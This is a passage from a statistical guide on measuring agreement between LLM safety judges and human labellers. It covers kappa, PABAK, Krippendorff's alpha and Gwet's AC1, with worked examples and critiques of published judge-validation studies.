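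In a more extreme case, the judge can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones within either category. If it flags a random 80% of the answers in one category and a random 5% in another of equal size, and human raters flag the same proportions, its kappa is 0 in each category. The pooled kappa is 0.58, because the judge flags more answers in the category where humans also flag more. A pooled kappa therefore doesn't show that a judge can pick out the harmful answers within a category.

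An evaluator can use kappa to compare two judges when both label the same answers and are scored against the same reference labels. Even then, the scales differ slightly. Erdmann and colleagues point out that kappa's chance term depends on each procedure's own label rates. A judge that flags more answers therefore has a different chance agreement, and so a different zero point, from one that flags fewer.

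### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two unexpected behaviors of kappa, which many later papers call the kappa paradoxes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through both with invented data.

One paradox is that kappa can be low although observed agreement is high. In the following tables, two raters label 100 subjects:

| Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Kappa |
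|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

The raters in the second row agree just as often as those in the first, but their kappa is less than half as high because they answer "yes" far more often than "no". The raters in the third row agree most often, yet their kappa is negative. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* has a similar example, in which two rheumatologists look for disease progression in 46 radiographs. They agree on 38 in both versions of the data, but kappa is higher when they see progression in 37% of radiographs than when they see it in 80%.

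The other paradox is that raters who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than raters who use them at the same rate, even when observed agreement is the same. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa (2010)* proves this for any number of categories. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* illustrates it with two tables. In both, the raters agree on "yes" for 60% of subjects and on "no" for 20%. If the remaining 20% splits evenly, so that each rater says "yes" alone on 10%, kappa is 0.52. If all the disagreements go in one direction, kappa rises to 0.55, even though one rater is now consistently more lenient than the other, which most people would consider worse.

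Both effects come from chance agreement, and two indices show how. Byrt and two co-authors proposed them in 1993 for reporting alongside kappa, as Shankar and Bangdiwala recount. The prevalence index (PI) is the share of items that both raters call positive minus the share that both call negative. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, as a share of all items. In the running example, PI is (40 − 920) / 1,000 = −0.88, and BI is (10 − 30) / 1,000 = −0.02. A little algebra gives

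chance agreement = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2.

When most items in a sample fall into one category, PI² is large, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. A large BI² has the opposite effect, and it occurs when the judges' disagreements run mostly in one direction.

When harm is rare and agreement is high, only the first of these effects matters, so an evaluator who sees a low kappa can ignore the bias paradox. BI can't be larger than the share of answers on which the raters disagree, which is 4% in the running example, so BI² is at most 0.0016, while PI² is 0.77. If the 40 harmful and 920 harmless agreements stay fixed, kappa is 0.645 when the 40 disagreements are split evenly and 0.648 when they all fall on one side.

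Published examples can also make the bias effect look larger than it is. Shankar and Bangdiwala contrast two tables with 90% agreement. One has equal label rates and a kappa of 0.44, and the other has unequal rates and a kappa of 0.74. But the second table is also much less lopsided, with a PI of 0.50 instead of 0.80, and its kappa would still be 0.73 if its BI were zero.

### PABAK

Byrt and co-authors also proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It sets both indices to zero, which makes chance agreement 0.5, so

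PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1.

With two labels, this is the coefficient S under another name, and it gives 0.92 for the running example. Erdmann and colleagues recommend it as one option for rare conditions, because it has a clear zero point and doesn't swing with prevalence as kappa does. (Their preferred option, if the truth is available, is to measure sensitivity and specificity.)

The word "adjusted" is misleading, however. PABAK is the kappa that a balanced sample would give if observed agreement stayed at 96%. At a prevalence of 50%, agreement would actually fall to 88.4% and kappa would be 0.77, because the judge makes more mistakes on harmful answers than on harmless ones. PABAK can't account for this because it is calculated from observed agreement alone.

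PABAK therefore has all the weaknesses of observed agreement. A judge that misses 30 of the 50 harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones agrees with people 96% of the time, so its PABAK is 0.92. The judge that misses only 10 harmful answers has the same PABAK, but its kappa is 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the judge that misses 30.

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to observed agreement when most subjects fall in one cell. This is an advantage only if observed agreement is the right measure. B is the sum of the squared agreement counts divided by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. It is 0.956 for the judge in the running example and 0.950 for the pass-everything judge, so it hardly separates them. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends another proposed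 remedy, Gwet's AC1, for general use.

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested replacing the single number with two, which is more informative. Positive agreement is twice the number of answers that both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags from both. Negative agreement is the same calculation for passes. In the running example, positive agreement is 80 / 120 = 0.67 and negative agreement is 1,840 / 1,880 = 0.98. The judge and the people therefore nearly always agree on which answers to pass, but agree much less on which to flag.

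Positive agreement is the same as the F1 score that machine-learning papers report. When harm is rare, it nearly equals kappa. Here positive agreement is 0.67 and kappa is 0.65, and at a prevalence of 1% they are 0.32 and 0.31. They are close because when nearly every answer is harmless and both raters pass it, the count of joint passes cancels out of kappa's numerator and denominator. This leaves the formula for positive agreement, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct flags, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. So when harm is rare, kappa in practice measures how well two raters agree about flags.

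### The gap between kappa and phi

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Rao and Callison-Burch show that for such labels it equals Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient, so reporting several of these for a harmful-or-harmless judge adds no information.

Kappa differs only slightly from phi. Both coefficients divide p(1 − p)J by a mean of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p), but kappa uses the arithmetic mean and phi uses the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. For any judge better than chance, the two are equal only when the judge and the people flag equally often (p = q). In the running example, the numerator is 0.0365, the arithmetic mean is 0.0565 and the geometric mean is 0.0556, so kappa is 0.646 and phi is 0.656.

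A gap between kappa and phi therefore indicates that the judge and the people flag at different rates, but it is a weak signal unless the rates differ greatly. The judge in the running example flags 40% more answers than people do, and the gap is only 0.01. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which the judge flags half as many items as the human, with a kappa of 0.64 and a phi of 0.69. When prevalence is 1%, the judge in the running example flags nearly four times as many answers as people do, and kappa is 0.31 and phi is 0.39.

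The gap is mainly useful for checking a paper that reports both coefficients but no counts. It doesn't show whether the judge flags too much or too little, and it doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge can flag the right number of answers and still pick the wrong ones. If the flag rates are available, 7% against 5% is easier to interpret. Phi also falls when harmful items are rare, from 0.78 at 50% prevalence to 0.39 at 1%.

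### The case for kappa

Defenders of kappa accept that it falls when one label is rare, but argue that a coefficient of this kind should. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* reports the statistician Werner Vach's view that kappa's dependence on label rates is no reason to discard it, because the dependence follows from defining kappa as a measure of how far observed agreement exceeds chance agreement. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, add that AC1 can't simply replace kappa because it compares observed agreement with something conceptually different.

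The simplest argument for kappa comes from the pass-everything judge. In the running example, its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so its kappa is 0. For this reason, the blog post *Why kappa? (2022)* considers kappa "orders of magnitude better than raw agreement", though it accepts that the arguments against kappa are sound.

OpenAI's moderation classifier agreed with Wan and colleagues' labels less often than a judge that passes everything would have, even though it caught 13 of the 48 harmful answers. Kappa is a fairer measure here, because on the same answers the classifier scores 0.21 and the judge that passes everything scores 0.

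Kappa's fall also makes sense if kappa is read as a measure of reliability. Erdmann and colleagues consider "agreement corrected for chance" a poor description, because chance raters are imaginary and nothing explains why they would use the labels at the same rates as the real ones. They prefer to read kappa as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items being rated. A bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram reliably separates adults by weight but not newborn babies, because babies' weights differ so little. Likewise, if nearly all answers are harmless, there are few real differences to detect, and the judge's errors make up most of the variation in its verdicts.

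On this reading, a low kappa on rare harm signals a problem for anyone who uses the judge's flags. At a prevalence of 1%, the judge in the running example has an observed agreement of 96.7%, but about four in five of its flags are wrong. Anyone who reads the flagged answers, or compares them with the rest, will be looking mostly at harmless text.

A sample with almost no harmful answers can't show that the judge recognises harm, however often it agrees with people. Zec and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials, partly by whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. On that question, observed agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and treat the low kappa as a failure of the statistic.

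But the evaluators' label counts support the low kappa. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it 4 and 6 times. All three agreed on 48 trials, every one of them "individual", so the other two both chose "community" on only one trial. Despite 84% agreement, the data contain practically no evidence that the three can recognise a community trial. The confidence interval for kappa runs from −1 to 1, so they may be able to.

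When few answers are harmful, kappa is unstable as well as low. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example in which two raters label 100 subjects and agree that only one is positive, which gives a kappa of 1.0. If one rater then marks one more subject as positive, kappa falls to 0.66. A low kappa in such a sample is weak evidence that the judge is bad, just as high agreement is weak evidence that it is good.

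Kappa's critics and defenders are asking different questions. The critics want to know how accurate the raters are, and they are right that kappa doesn't isolate this. The defenders want to know how well the ratings separate the items in a particular population, which depends partly on prevalence. An evaluator choosing a judge for many models with different harm rates is asking the critics' question. An evaluator deciding whether to trust individual flags on a single model's answers is asking the defenders' question, though the share of flags that are correct answers it more directly.

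Neither side's argument covers ratings that are not independent. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies (2005)* lists non-independence, along with prevalence and bias, as a factor that can change the size of kappa. If labellers have seen the judge's verdict, kappa will be too high, and no index or adjustment computed from the four cells can reveal the inflation.

### A validation with 95.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67

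*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's safety depends on how a harmful request is worded. The researchers sent 370 requests to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers. As one check, GPT-4o also judged 250 of them. The two judges agreed on whether an answer was harmful 95.2% of the time, and kappa was 0.67.

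The paper gives enough information to reconstruct the table of the judges' verdicts. One judge flagged 21 answers and the other 19, and they disagreed on 12, so both flagged 14, the first alone flagged 7, and the second alone flagged 5. Both passed the remaining 224. They therefore disagreed on nearly half of the 26 answers that at least one of them flagged. The PABAK of 0.90 gives some support to the paradox reading, in which the judges agree almost perfectly and the rarity of harm has lowered kappa, but kappa comes much closer than observed agreement to describing how they handle possible harm.

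Whether that level of agreement is good enough depends on the claim. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their overall harm rates do not depend on which judge they used, and the similar totals (8.4% and 7.6%) support this for the two judges they compared. The similar totals also explain why phi, at 0.67, is almost exactly equal to kappa. But they don't show that the judges flagged the same answers, and the paper's main finding depends on individual answers. For 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, the paper reports that the original wording drew a safe answer and at least one rewording drew a harmful one.

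Each request has four rewordings, and so four chances for a false alarm. If 2% to 3% of answers were falsely flagged, roughly the share that only one judge flagged, and these errors fell at random, then 8% to 11% of requests would falsely appear to have a harmful rewording. This estimate is pessimistic because some disputed flags are surely correct and the judge may repeat its errors on the same request. Zhou and colleagues found that repeating the original wording five times produced no new harmful verdicts on two models. This rules out random variation in the verdicts, but not mistakes that a particular wording causes.

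Their other check is reassuring on this point. One person labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and kappa with the judge was 0.86. But the researchers deliberately included extra harmful answers in this sample, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that Claude agrees with people much better than with GPT-4o. If half of the 185 were harmful and the judge made both kinds of error equally often, a kappa of 0.86 would mean a sensitivity and specificity of 0.93. At a prevalence of 10%, close to the rates in the main data, the same judge would have a kappa of about 0.69. Agreement in the two checks may therefore be more similar than the kappas of 0.86 and 0.67 suggest.

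The same caution applies to the paper's comparison of languages. Kappa was 0.92 for English answers, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed-language ones, and the paper concludes that the judge's reliability is stable. But it doesn't report how many answers in each group were harmful, so the differences could be due to the judge, the prevalence of harmful answers or chance.

### A validation that chose kappa for its robustness

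Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots answer people with symptoms of psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions, collected answers from four models, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it validates the user's delusion. Two people independently answered all 448 questions, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, then settled disagreements by discussion. Against these consensus labels, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74.

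Reese and colleagues chose kappa over F1 because they expected mostly "no" verdicts and considered kappa robust to class imbalance. A judge that always answers "no" would indeed have a kappa of 0, but it would also have an F1 of 0. Kappa is not robust for a judge of given accuracy, because its value changes with the proportion of "no" answers and gets closer to F1 as that proportion grows.

This affects comparisons between questions but not the ranking of the three judges, which all answered the same questions about the same texts. Kappas for individual questions ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The three-judge vote scored 0.97 on whether an answer fails to recommend professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellishes a delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that the second question is harder to judge because it is more abstract.

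That is plausible, but rare "yes" labels could produce the same pattern. Each question has only 64 answers. Suppose the vote and the people disagree on four of them, two in each direction. If each labels half of the answers "yes", kappa is 0.88. If each labels only three "yes", with one in common, kappa is 0.30. The paper doesn't give "yes" counts for individual questions, so a reader can't tell whether the judges struggled to identify embellishment or the models seldom embellished.

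The overall kappa of 0.75 has a related problem because it pools the questions about all seven behaviours. If some behaviours are common and others rare, a judge raises this kappa just by answering "yes" more often to the questions about the common ones. Reporting a table of the four counts for each question would resolve both problems.

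## Krippendorff's alpha for several raters, missing labels and graded scales

Cohen's kappa needs exactly two raters who have both labelled every answer. Safety datasets often have three or more raters, missing labels, or harm scores from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no labels. Krippendorff's alpha can handle all of these. For that reason, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Alpha doesn't solve the problem of rare labels, because with two raters and yes-or-no labels it almost equals kappa.

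### Calculating alpha with a missing label

Alpha starts from disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same answer differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the sample would differ. As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the chance level.

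Suppose that three people label five answers, and one of them skips the last.

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | harmless |
| 3 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 4 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 5 | harmless | harmful | – |

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, arranges such data in a coincidence matrix, which counts pairs of labels on the same answer. Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, so an answer with three labels has six pairs and an answer with two labels has two. Each pair then counts as one divided by the number of other labels on that answer. For answer 2, the six pairs are two harmful–harmful, two harmful–harmless and two harmless–harmful, and each counts as a half. The answer therefore adds 1 to each of three cells, or 3 in total, one for each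 of its labels. Adding up all five answers gives this matrix:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The totals are 6 harmful and 8 harmless labels. Observed disagreement is 4/14, or 0.286. Expected disagreement is the chance of drawing one harmful and one harmless label when two of the 14 are drawn at random without replacement. This is 2 × 6 × 8 / (14 × 13), or 0.527. Alpha is 1 − 0.286/0.527 = 0.46.

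Suppose that only rater A labels a sixth answer, and labels it harmless. That label has no other label to pair with, so it adds nothing to any cell or to the number of harmless labels, and alpha stays at 0.46. In Krippendorff's example, four observers give 41 labels to 12 items, but one item has only one label, so the calculation uses 40 labels.

Alpha therefore measures agreement only on the answers that at least two raters labelled, and these may not be typical. In the cheaper labelling plan described earlier, other raters label only the answers that the first person marked harmful and a random sample of the rest. If the first person marked 69 of 1,000 answers as harmful and the sample is a tenth of the other 931, alpha is calculated from 162 answers, 43% of which that person marked harmful. Unless these answers are weighted, alpha doesn't measure agreement on the whole evaluation.

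Leaving out missing labels also assumes that whether a label is missing doesn't depend on how difficult the answer is. If people skip the answers they find hardest, alpha will be too high. The same applies to a judge's abstentions, which the evaluator may prefer to count as a third label.

### Distances between harm scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 5 is more serious than one between 4 and 5. Alpha can reflect this through a distance function, which assigns a size to every possible disagreement. Observed and expected disagreement then become average sizes instead of frequencies. Gwet (2015) interprets these sizes as weights and proposes a simpler way to calculate alpha that resembles the usual steps for Fleiss' kappa.

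The nominal function gives every disagreement a size of 1, which suits unordered labels. The interval function squares the difference between the scores, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 1 against 2. The ordinal function uses only the order of the scores and how often raters used each one. It adds up the number of labels at the two scores being compared and at every score between them, subtracts half of the labels at the two end scores, and squares the result.

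Krippendorff's example uses scores from 1 to 5, which can stand for harm scores. The observers agreed completely on eight of the 11 items with at least two scores. On two others, one observer differed from the rest by one point, and on the last, the four observers gave 1, 2, 3 and 4. Alpha is 0.743 with the nominal function, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. The nominal value is lowest because that function counts one-point disagreements as heavily as larger ones.

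The difference can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3 for how strong they made an election challenger look. Most disagreements were one step apart. Nominal alpha was 0.48, while ordinal and interval alpha were both 0.76. According to R Documentation's *calculate Krippendorff's alpha reliability coefficient*, the irr package for R lists "nominal" first among its options for the level of measurement. An evaluator with harm scores could easily compute nominal alpha by mistake, and so should set this option explicitly.

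Ordinal alpha weights disagreements in a surprising way when most answers are harmless. Suppose raters give 1,000 scores, of which 900 are 1 and each of the other four scores occurs 25 times. The table shows how much each disagreement counts relative to one between 1 and 2.

| Disagreement | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 against 5 | 1 | 1.35 | 16 |
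| 2 against 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 4 against 5 | 1 | 0.003 | 1 |

Because so many labels are 1, the ordinal function places 1 far from every other score and the other scores very close together. Ordinal alpha therefore penalises a judge only a third more for giving a 1 when people gave a 5 than for giving a 1 when people gave a 2. Interval alpha is closer to what most safety evaluators would want, provided they accept that the steps between scores are equal.

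Neither is ideal if the evaluator will turn the scores into a harm rate. With a cutoff of 3, a disagreement between 2 and 3 changes the verdict, while one between 3 and 5 doesn't, even though its interval distance is four times as large. The evaluator should instead apply the cutoff first and calculate alpha from the resulting yes-or-no labels.

### Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

For two raters who have both labelled all N answers, alpha is Scott's pi with a tiny correction:

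alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / 2N

Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. In the running example, people labeled 50 answers harmful and the judge labeled 70, so 120 of the 2,000 labels, or 6%, are "harmful". Chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872. With observed agreement of 0.96, pi is (0.96 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.6454. Alpha's small-sample correction adds 0.0002, so alpha is 0.646, the same as kappa to three decimal places.

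The correction arises because chance agreement in alpha is based on drawing two labels without replacement, whereas pi in effect uses replacement. It matters only for very small samples. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two observers label 10 items and agree on 6. Pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095.

Alpha therefore falls as harm becomes rarer, just as kappa does, so switching from kappa to alpha doesn't help when harm is rare. If the judge in the running example keeps its sensitivity and specificity while prevalence drops from 5% to 1%, both coefficients fall to 0.31.

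Alpha avoids the kappa paradox about unequal label rates, which is one of Hayes and Krippendorff's objections to kappa. If the 960 agreements in the running example stay fixed, alpha is 0.646 however the 40 disagreements are divided. The gain is very small, because kappa hardly changes either. Pooling also gives the pass-everything judge an alpha of −0.03, whereas its kappa is exactly 0.

With more than two raters, the close relative of alpha is Fleiss' kappa. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out. It averages the agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for R raters who each give a yes-or-no label to all N items:

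alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (N × R)

With three raters, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ by about 0.001, so reporting both for such data adds almost no information.

### Six judges, six languages and six criteria

In the translation study mentioned earlier, Vishnubhotla and colleagues took two groups of requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. One had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as whether to grant someone a loan. The other had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them, and Google Translate translated the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave enough warnings,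 and handled cultural details well.

To measure a judge's consistency with itself, the researchers treated its verdicts on the six language versions of an answer as if they came from six raters. They reported alpha alongside overlap, the percentage of verdicts that matched. On the advice requests, the two often diverged:

| Judge | Question | Overlap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Refusal | 100% | undefined |
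| GPT-4o-mini | Safety | 100% | undefined |
| Command-A | Refusal | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Refusal | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Refusal | 99.37% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Helpfulness | 99.68% | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Safety | 98.75% | 0.29 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Refusal | 99.88% | 0.86 |

Command-A and Gemini have practically the same overlap on refusals, but Command-A's alpha is 0.00 and Gemini's is 0.86. A handful of verdicts can account for this difference. There are 300 answers in six languages, so each judge gave up to 1,800 verdicts. If Command-A labelled only one version of one answer a refusal, that verdict would differ from those on the other five versions. Then 5 of the 4,500 pairs of verdicts would differ, giving an overlap of 99.89% and an alpha of exactly zero. A single refusal gives an alpha of zero however large the sample, because no other verdict can match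 it.

Gemini's figures fit a judge that called one answer a refusal in all six languages and another in only one. GPT-4o-mini apparently found no refusals, so its expected disagreement is zero and alpha is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing zero by zero. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note about an online calculator, explains that Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are also undefined in this situation. The three results (undefined, 0.00 and 0.86) could therefore come from zero, one and seven "refusal" verdicts, respectively, out of 1,800.

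Vishnubhotla and colleagues trust a judge's consistency only when overlap and alpha are both high, and they attribute high overlap with a low alpha to how common one label is. They are right that high overlap is weak evidence of reliability in that case, but the low alpha isn't evidence of inconsistency either. GPT-4o-mini almost never refused to give advice, so the judges had almost no refusals to recognise. When refusals were more common, Gemma recognised them consistently, with an alpha for refusals of 0.96 on the requests about violence and 0.82 on paraphrases of the English advice answers.

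The safety question provides slightly more evidence of real inconsistency. Command-A's overlap of 98.67% and alpha of 0.09 imply that it labeled roughly 13 of the 1,800 versions unsafe, and that when it labeled an answer unsafe in one language, it usually labeled the same answer safe in the others. Thirteen verdicts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The skew also complicates the paper's finding that judges are more reliable on violence than on advice. On the safety question, Gemini and Haiku had both higher overlap and higher alpha for violence, which supports the finding. The other four judges had lower overlap for violence, but three of them had higher alpha, possibly because safe and unsafe verdicts were more evenly mixed there. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, had an undefined alpha for advice.

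These figures don't show which verdicts were correct, because the study had no reference labels for safety. One answer predicted a person's credit score without any warning. Gemini judged it safe in English and unsafe in Hindi, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. If Gemini had called it safe in all six languages, its consistency would have been higher, but all six verdicts would have been wrong. Some changes of verdict between languages may be justified, because machine translation can alter an answer's meaning.

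### Whether alpha should be low when labels hardly vary

Krippendorff considers a low alpha correct when nearly every label is the same. He writes that alpha is zero when observers can't distinguish among the items or when they label at random. If nearly every label is "harmless", the labels contain almost no evidence that the raters can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff also requires a sample large enough to represent the diversity of the material. On this view, an evaluator whose labels vary too little needs a better sample rather than a different coefficient.

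According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a growing number of authors since 2013 have complained about paradoxical results from chance-corrected coefficients, especially kappa and alpha.

Like the similar defence of kappa, Krippendorff's argument is convincing when the question is whether raters can recognise harm. But he and Hayes go too far when they also describe zero as the absence of reliability. Alpha is near zero for raters who guess at random, and also for careful raters who agree on 999 harmless answers and differ on one borderline case. The data are evidence of unreliability in the first case but show very little either way in the second. To tell such cases apart, a reader needs to know how often each rater used each label. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting these counts and marking the coefficient as not applicable when all of a rater's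 labels are the same.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend choosing a minimum acceptable alpha and estimating the probability that the true value is below it. They dismiss significance tests of whether agreement is better than chance, because data can pass such a test and still be far too unreliable to use.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a judge recognises harm equally well in six languages can make sure the sample includes enough clearly harmful answers in each language. Alpha will then describe this enriched sample rather than the original evaluation, but it will at least be relevant to the evaluator's question.

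### What a pooled alpha hides

Alpha accepts any number of raters, so three people and a model judge can go into one calculation, but this treats the judge as a fourth person. Krippendorff requires coders to be freely replaceable, and he distinguishes agreement among such coders from accuracy, which is agreement with a trusted standard. Validating a judge against reference labels tests its accuracy.

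Pooling the judge with the human raters can make a useless judge look acceptable. Suppose that three people agree on all 1,000 labels in the running example. Alpha for the three people and the judge together is 0.81, although alpha between the judge and the people is only 0.65. If the judge instead passes everything, the pooled alpha is still 0.65, because half of the six pairs of raters consist of two people who always agree. This equals the real judge's alpha with the people. The AltRA-Test, described earlier, avoids this problem because its benchmark is the all-human panel, whose alpha would be 1 here.

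A single alpha for a pool of judges can hide the fact that one judge causes most of the disagreement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues treated their six judges as raters of the same advice answers, alpha for the safety question was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, with overlaps of 74% to 79%. (The French and Farsi figures are identical, which may be a copying error.) They take this as a sign that the judges don't share a definition of safety, but much of the disagreement came from one judge with a stricter standard. Haiku labelled most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, and it matched the other judges only 45% of the time. The reported averages imply that the other five matched one another on about 93% of answers. Those five may still have disagreed about the few answers they flagged, and a table of verdicts for each pair of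 judges would show whether they did.

The raters can also be repeated runs of the same judge, in which case alpha measures only how stable that judge is. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score each answer in a general benchmark five times on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha across the five runs was 0.908, while the correlation with human scores was 0.666. Removing the scoring criteria and the reference answer from the judge's instructions lowered the correlation to 0.487 but hardly changed alpha, which was 0.896.

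## Gwet's AC1 and what its higher values mean

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha fall when harmful answers are rare, because their estimates of chance agreement grow as one label becomes more dominant. The chance estimate in Gwet's AC1 shrinks instead. In the running example, AC1 is 0.955 and kappa is 0.65 for the same table. AC1 avoids the kappa paradoxes, but a judge that passes every answer still scores 0.947 on it.

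### How Gwet derives the chance term

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objects that kappa treats every label as a possible guess. In the running example, kappa's chance agreement is 0.887, as if the judge and the people might have agreed by luck on 887 of the 1,000 answers. Most of those answers, such as a recipe for bread, were probably easy to label without guessing.

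In Gwet's model, a rater who recognises the right label gives it, and a rater who doesn't recognise it tosses a fair coin. Agreement counts as chance agreement if at least one of the two raters tossed a coin. The probability of chance agreement is therefore half the probability that at least one rater tosses a coin, because a coin toss matches the other rater's label half the time.

Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it from the labels. Let r be the average flag rate, which is the mean of the shares that the two raters label harmful. If the raters guessed on every answer, r would be about 0.5. If nearly all the labels are the same, the raters can't have tossed many coins. Gwet measures how close the labels come to an even split by dividing their variance, r(1 − r), by its largest possible value, 0.25. This gives 4r(1 − r) as the approximate probability of a guess,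 so

chance agreement = ½ × 4r(1 − r) = 2r(1 − r).

AC1 uses this term in the same formula as kappa. In the running example people label 5% of the answers harmful and the judge flags 7%, so r is 0.06 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113. Then

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.955.

With more than two labels, the chance term is the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels, divided by one less than the number of labels. Here π is the share of all ratings that use a given label. Zec and colleagues note that the chance term can't exceed 0.5.

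The approximation is reasonable in only one direction. Lopsided labels rule out much coin-tossing, but an even split doesn't show that anyone guessed, since half the answers may really be harmful. The approximation can be far off even for lopsided labels. In the running example, it implies that someone guessed on 23% of the answers. Coin tosses on that many answers would produce disagreement on about 11% of all answers, but the judge and the people disagree on only 4%.

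Under Gwet's coin-toss model, reliability can be calculated from observed agreement alone, without the label rates. Raters in this model disagree only when someone guesses, and then half the time, so the probability that someone guesses is twice the observed disagreement. The other half of these cases are chance agreements, so chance agreement equals observed disagreement. If A is observed agreement, the reliability that AC1 tries to estimate is (2A − 1) / A, which is 0.958 here.

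Those assumptions fit the judge in the running example badly. Gwet assumes that each rater's sensitivity equals its specificity, as it would if all mistakes came from guessing between the two labels with equal probability. A judge that made 40 mistakes this way would miss about 2 of the 50 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 38 harmless ones, whereas the actual judge misses 10 and wrongly flags 30. A judge and a tired labeller may also both lean towards "harmless" when unsure. They will then agree on most doubtful answers without recognising which are harmful, and AC1 will treat nearly all of that agreement as genuine.

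### Why AC1 barely separates a working judge from a useless one

The judge that passes everything has an observed agreement of 0.95 and an average flag rate of 0.025. Its chance agreement is 0.049, so its AC1 is (0.95 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049) = 0.947. The working judge's AC1 is higher by less than 0.01, a smaller gap than in observed agreement.

A rearranged formula shows why:

AC1 = 1 − observed disagreement / [1 − 2r(1 − r)].

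When nearly all labels are the same, the denominator is close to 1 and AC1 is close to observed agreement. When the labels split evenly, the denominator is 0.5 and AC1 equals PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus one. For yes-or-no labels, AC1 always lies between observed agreement and PABAK, so it shares the weakness of observed agreement, which counts a missed harmful answer the same as a false alarm.

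As harm becomes rarer, the useless judge's AC1 rises above the working judge's. In the table, the working judge's sensitivity is fixed at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.968.

| Prevalence | Kappa, working judge | AC1, working judge | AC1, judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.770 | 0.200 |
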